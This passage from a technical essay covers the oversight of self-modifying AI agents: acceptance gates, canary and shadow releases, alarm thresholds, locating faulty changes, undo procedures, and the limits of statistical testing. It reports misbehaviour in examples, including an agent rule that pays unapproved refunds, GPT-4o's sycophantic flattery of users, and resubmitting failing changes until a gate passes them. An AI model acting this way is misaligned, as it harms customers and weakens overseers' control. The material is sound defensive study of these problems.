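| 4 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.363 | 0.741 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.018 | 0.377 |

A change that fixes four items and breaks none fails the test at the 0.05 level, because four wins without a loss could too easily happen by chance. A change that fixes 20 items and breaks eight passes when λ = 1, unless it exceeds the limit on losses. The harness would keep the first change, and it would reject the second if it happened to replay one of the eight broken items.

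SAGE would also have rejected the late-parcel rule. The rule scored 97 against the incumbent's 95, which means at best two wins and no losses, for a p of 0.25. The shop would have avoided the bad refund, but only because the rule's benefit was unproven. The tests would still have lacked a case that exposed the bad refund, and no way of counting wins and losses can make up for that.

Wang and colleagues tested the SAGE gate with four models on five benchmarks, using SkillOpt to propose every edit. They measured the regression rate, the share of already solved items that an accepted edit breaks. Compared with the old gate, SAGE lowered this rate in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark and left it unchanged in the other. With DeepSeek-V4, the rate fell from 36.5% to zero on LiveMath, a set of advanced mathematics questions, and from 42.8% to zero on OfficeQA, a set of questions about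 business documents.

Some of that drop was to be expected, since the gate limits almost exactly the quantity the researchers measured. The final scores are better evidence. They were higher with SAGE in all 20 combinations, by 8.73 points on average, and DeepSeek-V4's score on LiveMath rose from 34.15 to 48.78. A version that compared items in pairs but left out the statistical test gained 6.20 of those 8.73 points, so most of the benefit came from looking at individual items instead of the average.

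The method requires each result to be either right or wrong, and it counts a tiny loss as much as a disastrous one. Its error level applies to a single comparison, but SAGE reuses the same test items at every step, so errors can build up over a long series of changes.

### Looking for counterexamples

A gate can also search for the requests on which a new rule is most likely to fail. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) call this falsification-gated self-evolution. The agent must state each lesson as a hypothesis that specifies when the rule applies, what the agent should then do, what result to expect, and which program can check that result.

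The supervisor applies the rule temporarily and runs three sets of tests, or probes:

- Eight target probes resemble the original failure but differ in their details. Performance on them must improve by at least 3 percentage points on average.
- Sixteen falsification probes look for cases where the rule does harm. At most 5% may fail, and since one failure in 16 is already 6.25%, the limit amounts to none.
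- Sixteen regression probes are tasks the agent already solves. The average loss on them must not exceed 1 percentage point.

The falsification probes distinguish this design. Some are close to the edge of the rule's stated conditions, and some are just outside them. Others are tasks that the agent has solved before, or decoys that look like the original failure but call for a different response.

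In one example, an agent mishandled a calendar request and then proposed that whenever a user mentions "reschedule", it should edit the existing event instead of creating a new one. The rule improved the target probes by 10.4 points but failed three of the 16 falsification probes, because it also applied when users wanted a second event or only a different reminder. Because the failures had something in common, the system narrowed the rule's conditions and tested it again. The new version required exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change its time. Its gain was smaller, at 7.6 points, but it failed none of the 16 probes and the gate accepted it. The system allows one such repair and rejects the rule if it still fails.

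In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 candidates. Of those it rejected, 101 had met the requirement on target probes, so a gate that tested only the target would have accepted them. These 101 candidates failed an average of 22.8% of their falsification probes. Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. With the full gate, 3.6% of accepted rules later turned out to be harmful, compared with 10.6% without falsification probes, 8.1% without regression probes, and 9.4% when a language model's opinion replaced the checking programs.

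At about eight per rule, targeted probes exposed roughly twice as many bad rules as randomly chosen tasks did. That would help a team that can replay only a few cases per round.

The paper includes a proof that accepted rules will probably meet the limits on new probes of the same kinds, but the proof covers a stricter gate than the one in the experiments, with confidence bounds in place of the measured rates. With 16 regression probes, a single candidate and a 5% allowance for error, the upper bound on the average loss is at least 0.57, even if no probe got worse. The limit is 0.01, so the stricter gate would have rejected every candidate. Lowering the bound to the limit would take about 860 regression probes. The experimental results are therefore evidence that the looser gate works in practice, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

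Whether the search finds a counterexample also depends on which cases it tries. The late-parcel rule applied when a parcel was more than a week late, so probes at the edge of its conditions would have varied the delay. The rule was dangerous because it had no condition on price. The solved tasks or the target probes might have included an expensive parcel, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

### Stating the two requirements formally

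How much harm elsewhere can a shop tolerate if a change fixes enough failures? Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a condition. Let J be the agent's average reward over all user requests, where a reward of 1 is a perfect result, and let Z be the share of requests on which the incumbent fails. They measure a candidate by two quantities:

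- L is the average gain on the requests the incumbent fails, multiplied by Z. It is the contribution of the fixes to overall performance.
- D is the average size of the change, up or down, on the requests that the incumbent handles successfully.

The candidate then satisfies

J(candidate) − J(incumbent) ≥ L − (1 − Z) · D.

The inequality holds because, at worst, every change on the successful requests is a loss. An operator can therefore set a minimum λ (unrelated to the λ in SAGE) for L and a maximum δ for D. If λ > (1 − Z) · δ, every candidate that meets both limits improves the agent overall.

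If a refund agent fails 5% of requests and the shop allows an average change of 0.02 on the rest, the fixes must contribute more than 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. They can contribute at most 0.05, because only 5% of requests fail, so the candidate must recover more than 0.019 / 0.05 = 38% of what the agent loses on those requests.

In practice the supervisor only has estimates of L, D and Z, so the proposed gate adds a margin for error to each. If each estimate could be off by 0.01, the measured contribution would have to exceed 0.01 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 0.0388, which means the candidate would have to recover about 78% of the losses. If the error margins are valid, the theory puts an upper limit on the probability that the gate accepts a change that doesn't improve the agent.

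By the same arithmetic, this gate would reject every candidate, including good ones, once the agent's failure rate is low enough. Suppose the agent improves until it fails only 1% of requests. With the same allowance of 0.02, the fixes would have to contribute about 0.0198, but they can't contribute more than 0.01. The shop could lower the allowance, but it would then need more tests to measure such small changes. Cai and colleagues suggest measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming that the whole permitted change is harmful.

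Their condition concerns average reward, which suits the requirement to resolve 95% of ordinary requests but not the refund limit. An unapproved payment of 240 dollars would count as one more failed request, and enough improvements elsewhere could outweigh it. The shop still needs the payment program to enforce the refund limit, whether or not a change passes the gate.

### Fixing the permitted changes in advance

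In all of these designs, the agent may propose any change and the gate tests the result. Medical device regulators are more restrictive. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorized device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again, which is a poor fit for software that learns from new data. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

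In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of devices that use AI to describe in such a plan the specific changes they intend to make. The plan should include a protocol for developing and testing the changes, with the data to be used and the results a change must achieve. It should also assess the benefits and risks of the changes and explain how the tests will control those risks. A change generally needs a new application if it falls outside the plan or would give the device a different intended use.

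Such a plan for the refund agent might allow new rules about tone, delivery questions and the order in which the agent looks things up. It would specify the protected cases and the pass marks for each type of rule. A member of staff would review any rule about when to pay a refund. They would have seen the late-parcel rule on Monday and might have asked what happens when the parcel is expensive.

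Fixing the tests beforehand also prevents anyone from lowering the pass mark for a candidate they like. However, a plan can cover only the kinds of change that somebody foresaw, which is a reasonable restriction for a device that receives a few planned updates a year. An agent that rewrites its rules after every conversation would keep proposing changes that no plan describes, and the shop would have to either review them by hand or leave them out.

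## Isolating and undoing a harmful change

Any gate that accepts useful changes will sometimes accept a harmful one. The refund agent's late-parcel rule passed its tests on Monday and led to an unapproved payment of $240 on Thursday. The shop then had to stop the harm, work out which change had caused it and repair what it could. How well it could do these things depended largely on what it had set up before the change took effect.

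### Starting with a small share of requests

In a *canary release*, the new version handles a small share of requests while the current version handles the rest. If the new version does well, its share grows.

Suppose the shop handles 1,000 requests a day, of which five concern an expensive late parcel. If the late-parcel rule applied to every request, it would cause five bad refunds a day. If it applied to 5% of requests, it would cause about one every four days. This canary release hardly helps if the monitor reports the first bad refund and the supervisor withdraws the rule at once, because the shop loses one refund either way. But if the shop notices only when it checks its accounts a week later, a full release would have caused about 35 bad refunds, and the canary release about two.

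However, sending the new version only a small share of requests provides evidence slowly. Suppose the current version fails 5% of ordinary requests and the new version fails 8%. The new version would have to handle about 660 requests before a standard test at the 5% significance level had an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 50 requests a day, that takes almost two weeks. An agent that edits its rules after every conversation would make many more changes in that time, so the shop would have to delay them, test them in batches or accept weaker evidence.

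In a *shadow deployment*, the new version receives live requests but its actions have no effect, so no customers are put at risk. The supervisor can see, for example, that the new version would have paid a refund, but not how the customer would have replied.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a staged process for updating a simulated robot arm's skills, such as grasping and placing. A supervisor first checks that the rest of the system can still call the new version, that existing safety policies cover it, that it behaves acceptably and that the system can recover if it fails. The new version must also pass tests in an isolated sandbox. It then runs in a parallel simulator, because two versions can't share one arm the way they can share a website's visitors. After that, it can take control of the arm, but the supervisor keeps monitoring it and can restore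 the old version.

The researchers tested the initial checks on 18 harmless candidates and 24 with planted faults. The checks accepted all the harmless ones and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones. In a separate experiment, 40% of the regressions detected before activation appeared only in the shadow run.

They also compared the full process with immediate replacement over six rounds of upgrades. In the last round, the rate of unsafe activations averaged 60% with immediate replacement and zero with the staged process. Task success was 72.9% with immediate replacement, 67.4% with the staged process and 65.5% with no upgrades. The staged process kept only about a quarter of the average gain from upgrading, though results varied too much between runs to measure this share well. The faults were designed to violate the properties that the checks examine, so the experiment doesn't establish how the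 process would handle a fault nobody had anticipated.

### What an alarm is worth

The monitor's report of an unapproved refund is nearly conclusive, but most warning signs are weaker. Complaints may rise after a change because the change was bad, or because snow delayed parcels.

Suppose the supervisor watches 1,000 accepted changes, 50 of them harmful, and flags 90% of the harmful changes and 10% of the harmless ones. It catches 45 harmful changes and misses five, but it also raises 95 false alarms on the 950 harmless changes. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, point to a harmful change, even though the supervisor classifies 90% of each kind correctly.

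As with the gate's pass mark, moving the alarm threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table assumes that the supervisor gives each change a suspicion score and that the scores of harmful and harmless changes follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Harmful changes flagged | Harmless changes flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
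| high | 70% | 2% | 35 | 19 | 15 |
| middle | 90% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 5 |
| low | 98% | 30% | 49 | 285 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches ten more harmful changes but adds 76 false alarms, about eight per extra catch. Lowering it from middle to low catches four more but adds 190 false alarms, about 48 per extra catch. The middle threshold is therefore the best of the three if a miss is between 8 and 48 times as bad as a false alarm. The low threshold would be justified if a miss lets the agent pay out hundreds of large refunds, and the high one if a miss makes its replies slightly too long.

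As gates get better at rejecting harmful changes, a larger share of alarms are false. If only 1% of accepted changes were harmful, the middle threshold would produce nine true alarms and 99 false ones. Staff who found that 11 alarms in 12 were false might well stop investigating them properly.

A second test can remove many of the false alarms. If the supervisor retests the 140 flagged changes with a test that has the same error rates but makes independent errors, the second test would confirm about 40 of the 45 harmful changes and about 10 of the 95 harmless ones, so four in five confirmed alarms would be true. Misses would rise from five to nine or ten. If both tests used the same requests, their errors would probably coincide and the second test would help less. The supervisor can quarantine the flagged changes during the retest, so that most false alarms only delay a useful change.

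### Falling back to something simpler

Quarantining one suspect rule is easy because the agent can keep working without it. If the supervisor can't identify which change caused the harm, it may have to take the whole current version out of service, and something else must then handle the customers.

In 1975, Brian Randell proposed the *recovery block*, in which a program saves its state, runs its main routine and tests the result. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state and runs an alternative routine.

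*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A team has a fast sorting program it can't prove correct and a slow one it has proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but can't add, delete or alter any, and a short check tests whether the finished list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, so that program could rewrite itself freely.

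A recovery block needs a way to test the result before anyone uses it, but for a machine in motion, there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, instead checks whether a simple, trusted controller could still recover after the command, which is easier to determine. The complex controller keeps control unless this check fails, in which case the simple controller takes over. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a general technique for keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

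To see why timing matters, suppose a car is approaching a wall and its trusted controller can only brake, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the supervisor checks twice a second, the car can travel another 10 metres before the next check. The supervisor must therefore hand over to the brake while at least 50 metres remain, even if the complex controller was about to brake by itself. The NF-15B's 6 g limit did not allow for momentum in this way.

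According to Sha, the Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, and its secondary controller relies on control laws from the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilize.

In Simplex, faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one or the software that switches between them. The simple controller has to start in time and work despite every fault the designers allowed for, and the designers have to know which states it can recover from.

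Many language-model tasks can't meet these requirements. No simple program can give good advice about coats, so nothing trusted is available to take over. The supervisor also has no equation, like the one for braking distance, to calculate when a customer has been misled so badly that nobody can put it right. Stopping isn't always safe either. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave them split between the old database and the new one.

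The shop can still use weaker fallbacks. A fixed form can collect the order number and pass the request to staff, but if the agent normally handles 1,000 requests a day and staff can handle 100, most customers will have to wait. An earlier version of the agent can handle the full load, but nobody has proved that version correct, and it may share the fault.

### Finding the change responsible

Suppose the agent has edited its rule file 64 times since the last version known to handle a request about an expensive late parcel correctly. The supervisor can rerun that request on the version produced by the 32nd edit. If that version handles it correctly, a later edit introduced the fault; otherwise, the 32nd edit or an earlier one did. Each test halves the number of edits that could have introduced the fault, so six tests find the first faulty version. Doubling the history to 128 edits adds only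 one test.

This search can mislead when two harmless changes do harm together. Suppose the agent adds eight rules, including these two:

- Rule 3 marks customers whose parcel is more than a week late as priority customers.
- Rule 6 tells the agent to pay priority customers at once, without waiting for approval.

Rules 3 and 6 together break the refund limit, although rule 3 alone changes nothing that matters and rule 6 alone has no effect if the shop has no priority customers. Testing each rule separately reveals no fault. A search through the versions in order identifies rule 6 as the cause, because the failure first appears when the agent adds it. Removing rule 6 stops the failure, but rule 3 stays in the file and can combine with the next rule about priority customers.

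Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, gives a method that finds both. It tests each half of the changes separately. If both halves pass, the failure must need at least one change from each, so the method searches each half while keeping the other in force. On the eight rules, it takes seven tests:

| Test | Rules in force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | passes |
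| 2 | 5–8 | passes |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5–8 | passes |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5–8 | fails |
| 5 | 3 and 5–8 | fails, so rule 3 is involved |
| 6 | 1–4, 5 and 6 | fails |
| 7 | 1–4 and 5 | passes, so rule 6 is involved |

In the worst case, when every change is needed to cause the failure, the method uses almost two tests per change. The supervisor can't get a clear result from some combinations of changes, such as one that includes a rule but not the tool it refers to. Zeller deals with these by trying smaller groups of changes, which takes about twice as many tests. Within a few hours, his program found the one change responsible for a failure among 178,000 changed lines of the GNU debugger.

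A language model's varying responses also make the search less reliable. One wrong test result sends the search into the wrong half, and if each test is correct 90% of the time, all six steps of the first search are correct only 53% of the time. Taking the majority result of five runs at each step raises this to about 95%, if the errors are independent, and requires 30 runs.

Harmful changes to a model's weights are even harder to isolate. Applying only half of the weight changes from a training round would create a model that training never produced, and engineers might learn little about the whole round from its failures. They can instead test parts of the training inputs separately, such as the data and the reward signals, but each test requires another training run.

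### Undoing a change when its effects remain

Restoring the old rule file removes the late-parcel rule, but other changes have effects that remain after the change is undone. For example, a new tool may have created files, opened network connections or altered settings that other parts of the agent use.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a language-model agent can supply a working undo procedure with each change it makes to its harness. For example, if the agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the changed harness contains only the number 60, so the agent must record the old value beforehand. If there was no time limit before, the undo procedure should delete the new one.

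Each candidate in EvoUndo has four parts: the change, a program that records the relevant state beforehand, a program that undoes the change, and a list of everything the change may affect. The supervisor tests each candidate from many starting states. It records the state, applies the change, undoes it, and compares the result with the original. It also tracks the change's effects independently, so an agent can't pass by leaving an effect off its list.

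The researchers gave 600 tasks to gpt-oss-120b, a language model with openly available weights. It produced 478 changes that did what the task required, but for 197 of them (41%) the undo procedure failed the test. Simple settings caused no such failures. The worst results came from changes to middleware, the chain of small programs that process each request in order. Of 100 middleware tasks, 75 produced a useful change that the agent couldn't reliably undo.

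Even with feedback from the supervisor and four attempts, the model at first repaired none of the 197 undo procedures, largely because the undo operations it was allowed to use didn't cover middleware, files or network connections. When the researchers added suitable operations, it repaired 180. After that, 461 of the 478 useful changes (96%) had an acceptable undo procedure.

Stricter testing made the accepted undo procedures more reliable but rejected more good ones. On 300 new tasks, the researchers raised the number of starting states used in development from two to 20. False acceptances fell from 16.8% to none observed, but the share of tasks with a successful repair fell from 49.7% to 35.0%. Among 50 tasks involving event listeners (programs that wait for a particular event), the strict test accepted no undo procedures, although 32 met the standard on the final hidden tests.

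Restoring only the values that a change touched is simpler than using EvoUndo and worked better in a direct comparison. Sah and colleagues made one change to a harness, then a legitimate later one, and tried to undo only the first. Restoring a full copy of the old state never worked, because it also erased the later change. When the two changes affected different parts of the harness, restoring only the touched values worked in all 300 cases, while EvoUndo worked in 243. When both changes affected the same part, restoring the values worked in 159 cases and EvoUndo in 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where the saved values failed. Saving and restoring the old values is therefore the better choice for an agent that changes only files and settings. Generated undo procedures may still be needed for things that can't be copied and restored, such as an open network connection, but the comparison didn't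 demonstrate an advantage there.

A change can also break the procedure for undoing it. Qin and colleagues give the example of a new grasping skill that grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. It grasps more reliably and stays within the force limit, but rollback relies on the skipped check. Before activating a change, their process tests whether it would break rollback. When they disturbed the arm after activation with sensor noise, delays and shifted objects, rollback restored safe operation in about 80% of attempts. They estimate from recorded runs that only 58% would have succeeded without the earlier test. Rollback would probably be harder on a real robot, because a simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm has to move back to a safe position, perhaps while holding something.

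Undoing a change may also require undoing what the agent learned from it. Suppose the refund agent notices on Tuesday that customers with late parcels are delighted, and records in its memory that quick refunds work well. Removing Monday's rule on Thursday doesn't remove this memory, so the agent might write a similar rule on Friday. To prevent that, the supervisor has to record which version of the agent produced each memory and review those from the bad version.

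### Actions that nobody can undo

EvoUndo restores only the harness, so it doesn't cover effects on outside services. The researchers note that irreversible effects require compensation, which is a new action that reduces the harm. An example is asking a customer to return the 240 dollars, though the customer may refuse.

The shop can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If the payment program holds refunds for 24 hours, a monitor that takes an hour to detect a problem can still stop them. However, honest customers also wait a day for their money.

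Capping what a change can do each day can also limit the total harm. If the payment program allows each new rule to pay out at most 500 dollars a day, and the shop always notices a bad rule within a week, the rule can't cost more than 3,500 dollars in refunds. The shop can work out this limit without knowing how likely the rule is to be bad, which is hard to estimate.

Limits on money don't cover every harmful action. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, a later message can't undo the disclosure. The supervisor has to block actions like this or require a person's approval first. The same applies to any action that deletes the records needed for a rollback.

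### Trying a withdrawn change again

The late-parcel rule had a sensible purpose, so the shop may want a corrected version. The agent could propose refunding the full price at once if a parcel is more than a week late and cost less than 100 dollars.

The shop should know why the old rule failed before it tests the new one. The new rule should pass every test, including the expensive late parcel case added after Thursday's failure. It should also have a working undo procedure and handle only a small share of requests at first.

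The supervisor should count how many times the agent submits the same change. With the gate from the refund example, a version that fails 8% of requests has an 18% chance of passing a test of 100 random requests. If the agent submits it five times and the supervisor draws new requests each time, it has a 63% chance of passing at least once. The supervisor can reduce this risk by requiring evidence that the cause has been fixed, or by using a much larger test for a change that has already failed.

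In the process Qin and colleagues describe, a version demoted after inconclusive tests can return to the sandbox or shadow run if someone requests a new evaluation. The listed rules include no such route for a version rolled back after activation, so a corrected version would presumably have to start again as a new candidate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's staff made the change, so it wasn't self-modification, but part of the training signal came from the model's users, much as the refund agent learns from its customers.

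OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before release. The model generally did well on the company's standard tests, including those of its behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results, those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the testers weren't explicitly asked to check for it, and no test required for release measured it.

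OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified holding back the update. It gave more weight to users' positive response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a reward in training. A model trained to win users' approval is likely to do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good for them. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The expert testers' judgement was less precise, but it did not come from user ratings, so it was more likely to reveal this fault.

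OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and the rollback couldn't undo advice they had already received.

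Finding the cause was harder than restoring the old model. The update combined several changes, including the new use of ratings, memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI, each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and in its account it did not report any experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

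OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also committed to acting on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. These changes lower the alarm threshold, so they will probably delay some harmless updates too.

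## What a clean test record shows about one version

After Thursday's bad refund, the shop writes a corrected version of the refund agent and tests it on 300 real refund requests picked at random. The agent never exceeds the refund limit. The shop wants to know how often this version might exceed the limit with customers. We assume for now that the agent sends refunds straight to the bank, with no payment program in between, so only the agent can keep refunds within the limit.

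### The 3/n bound

Let f be the probability that this version breaks the limit on a random refund request. If the tests are independent, the chance that n tests are all clean is (1 − f)ⁿ. With n = 300, that chance is about 0.2% if f is 2%, 5% if f is 1%, and 22% if f is 0.5%. The clean record is therefore strong evidence against a 2% failure rate, but weak evidence against a 0.5% rate.

The usual convention is to report the rate at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

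(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n.

At 95% confidence, then, n clean tests bound the failure rate at about 3/n.

| Clean tests | Failure rate is at most about | Violations this still allows in 10,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 500 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
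| 3,000,000 | one in a million | 0.01 |

The 95% means that if the true failure rate is above 1%, 300 tests will turn up at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that this version has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance also depends on how common bad versions were to begin with.

One failure in the 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The shop would presumably then fix the fault, creating a new version that has not been tested.

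Running three million tests is feasible for software. If each test takes a minute, one copy of the agent needs almost six years, but a thousand copies running in parallel need about two days. At ten cents a test, the total cost is 300,000 dollars. These tests cover only one version of the rule file, which the agent may rewrite after its next conversation.

### Why testing alone can't establish very low failure rates

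Some systems need much lower failure rates than a shop does. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement isn't extravagant, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this rate would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is some 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

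Butler and Finelli (1993) show the same obstacle in a different way in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculate how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait is over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

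Even if a team repairs each fault as it appears, reaching the required failure rate can take an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to published data from a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six repairs, then extended it to the rate that the ten-hour flight would need. On that trend, reaching that rate would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. Frequent faults show up early, so those that remain are rare and each repair lowers the failure rate less than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

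Redundancy is another hope, but separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because people find the same inputs hard and make similar mistakes. If three programs each failed on one input in a million, and they failed independently, two of them would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion, and a majority vote would almost never be wrong. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Testing can't easily show that a particular set of programs is independent, either. Butler and Finelli calculate that a joint failure rate a thousand times higher than independence implies could stay hidden through 100 years of tests. The same caution applies to using one language model to check another.

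Systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. The exception doesn't cover a flight controller, but it might cover a program that approves one large transfer a day.

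Littlewood and Strigini also work out what a clean record is worth to somebody who begins with no opinion about the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand clean hours of testing give an even chance of only another thousand, so an even chance of a billion clean hours requires a billion hours of clean testing. (Three billion is the figure for 95% confidence in the failure rate, which is a stronger claim.) If the shop counts refunds instead of hours, 300 clean tests give only about a 3% chance that the next 10,000 refunds will all be clean. An observer can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a stronger belief, and then most of the confidence comes from that belief. In the paper's example, someone who wants an even chance of a million clean hours after testing for a thousand must have more or less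 believed in the million before testing.

The lowest failure rate anyone can show depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available. Readers have often taken these papers to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, but in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini deny having claimed one. In 1993 they advised designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on extreme reliability from complex software, for instance by adding a simple, separate safety mechanism. The small payment program that enforces the refund limit is such a mechanism, and a proof about it is worth more than any number of tests the shop could afford.

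### Four premises, and how each one fails

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, that the checker recognises every failure, and that the version stays the same throughout. A team can violate any of these assumptions without noticing.

Monday's tests contained no expensive late parcels, so they didn't resemble use in the one respect that mattered. Random sampling helps but doesn't guarantee coverage. If five requests in 1,000 concern an expensive late parcel, a random sample of 300 contains none of them 22% of the time. Use also changes. If such parcels become ten times as common before Christmas, a version that mishandles them will fail ten times as often, although nobody has edited it. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result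 from one environment to the next. (An agent that can tell a test from a customer raises a harder version of this problem.)

Tests are not independent when they are near-copies of each other. Suppose a language model produces the 300 requests by rewording 30 originals, and the agent handles all ten wordings of a request equally well or badly. The shop then in effect has 30 tests, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Running the same test set on version after version also weakens the evidence. Real operation has similar repetition. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that decides many times a minute whether to override a self-driving car, and acknowledge that treating successive decisions as independent is at best an approximation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically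 Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops an assessment that does not assume independence but has to accept the most pessimistic conclusion the evidence allows.

A checker that misses failures makes the record look cleaner than it is. If it catches a random 80% of them, the bound rises only from 1% to 1.25%. If it misses a whole class, such as refunds paid as store vouchers, clean results give no bound on that class. More testing doesn't fix this. If there is a 1% chance that the checker marks everything as correct, three million clean results leave that chance at 1% or slightly above. This is why, as Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011, the main doubt moved to the testing equipment and the program that judges the results as computers made it easy to run many tests.

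The way a team records failures matters too. Salako and Muhammad invent a log of 50,000 decisions by the car's monitor, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would show only four failures, and an assessor couldn't tell whether all four were missed dangers. The researchers find that an assessor using such a log can make dangerously optimistic claims even when trying to be cautious. Judging each decision is also difficult, because if the monitor brakes and no accident follows, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

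A self-modifying agent most often breaks the premise that the version stays the same. If the refund agent edits its rule file halfway through the 300 tests, the shop has 150 tests of each version, which bound each version's failure rate, taken separately, at 2%. If it edits the file after every conversation, each version has one test, and a single clean test bounds the failure rate at 95%.

The old test results still hold for the old version, but it is hard to know how far they apply to the new one. Counting them in full assumes that the edit did no harm, which is what the shop wants to find out. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about bug fixes. Most statistical models of their day assumed that fixes work, but a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by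 the fix.

### Carrying evidence across a change

Discarding every old test after a one-line edit seems wasteful, and statisticians have methods for counting part of the earlier record. A Bayesian assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities assigned before the tests, and revises it as results arrive. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor specifies only a few facts about the prior, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors would give.

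Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this to a self-driving car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. The assessor in their example makes these statements:

- There is an 80% chance that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios in the cold season, and the same for the warm season.
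- There is a 90% chance that the warm season is no worse than the cold one.

The assessor wants to support the claim that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 warm-season scenarios. With only 200 clean warm-season scenarios, the lowest confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean cold-season scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, so they replace about 120 warm-season ones. Further cold-season scenarios add less and less, because they cannot remove the assessor's 10% doubt about whether the warm season is worse.

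Testing the new version reduces that doubt, as a simplified calculation for the refund agent shows. Suppose the old version never breaks the limit, and the shop thinks there is a 10% chance that the new edit makes the agent break it on 1% of refunds. Tests of the old version can't change the 10%, but 300 clean tests of the new version lower it to about 0.5%. If the harmful edit would cause violations on 0.1% of refunds instead, the same 300 tests lower it only to 7.6%.

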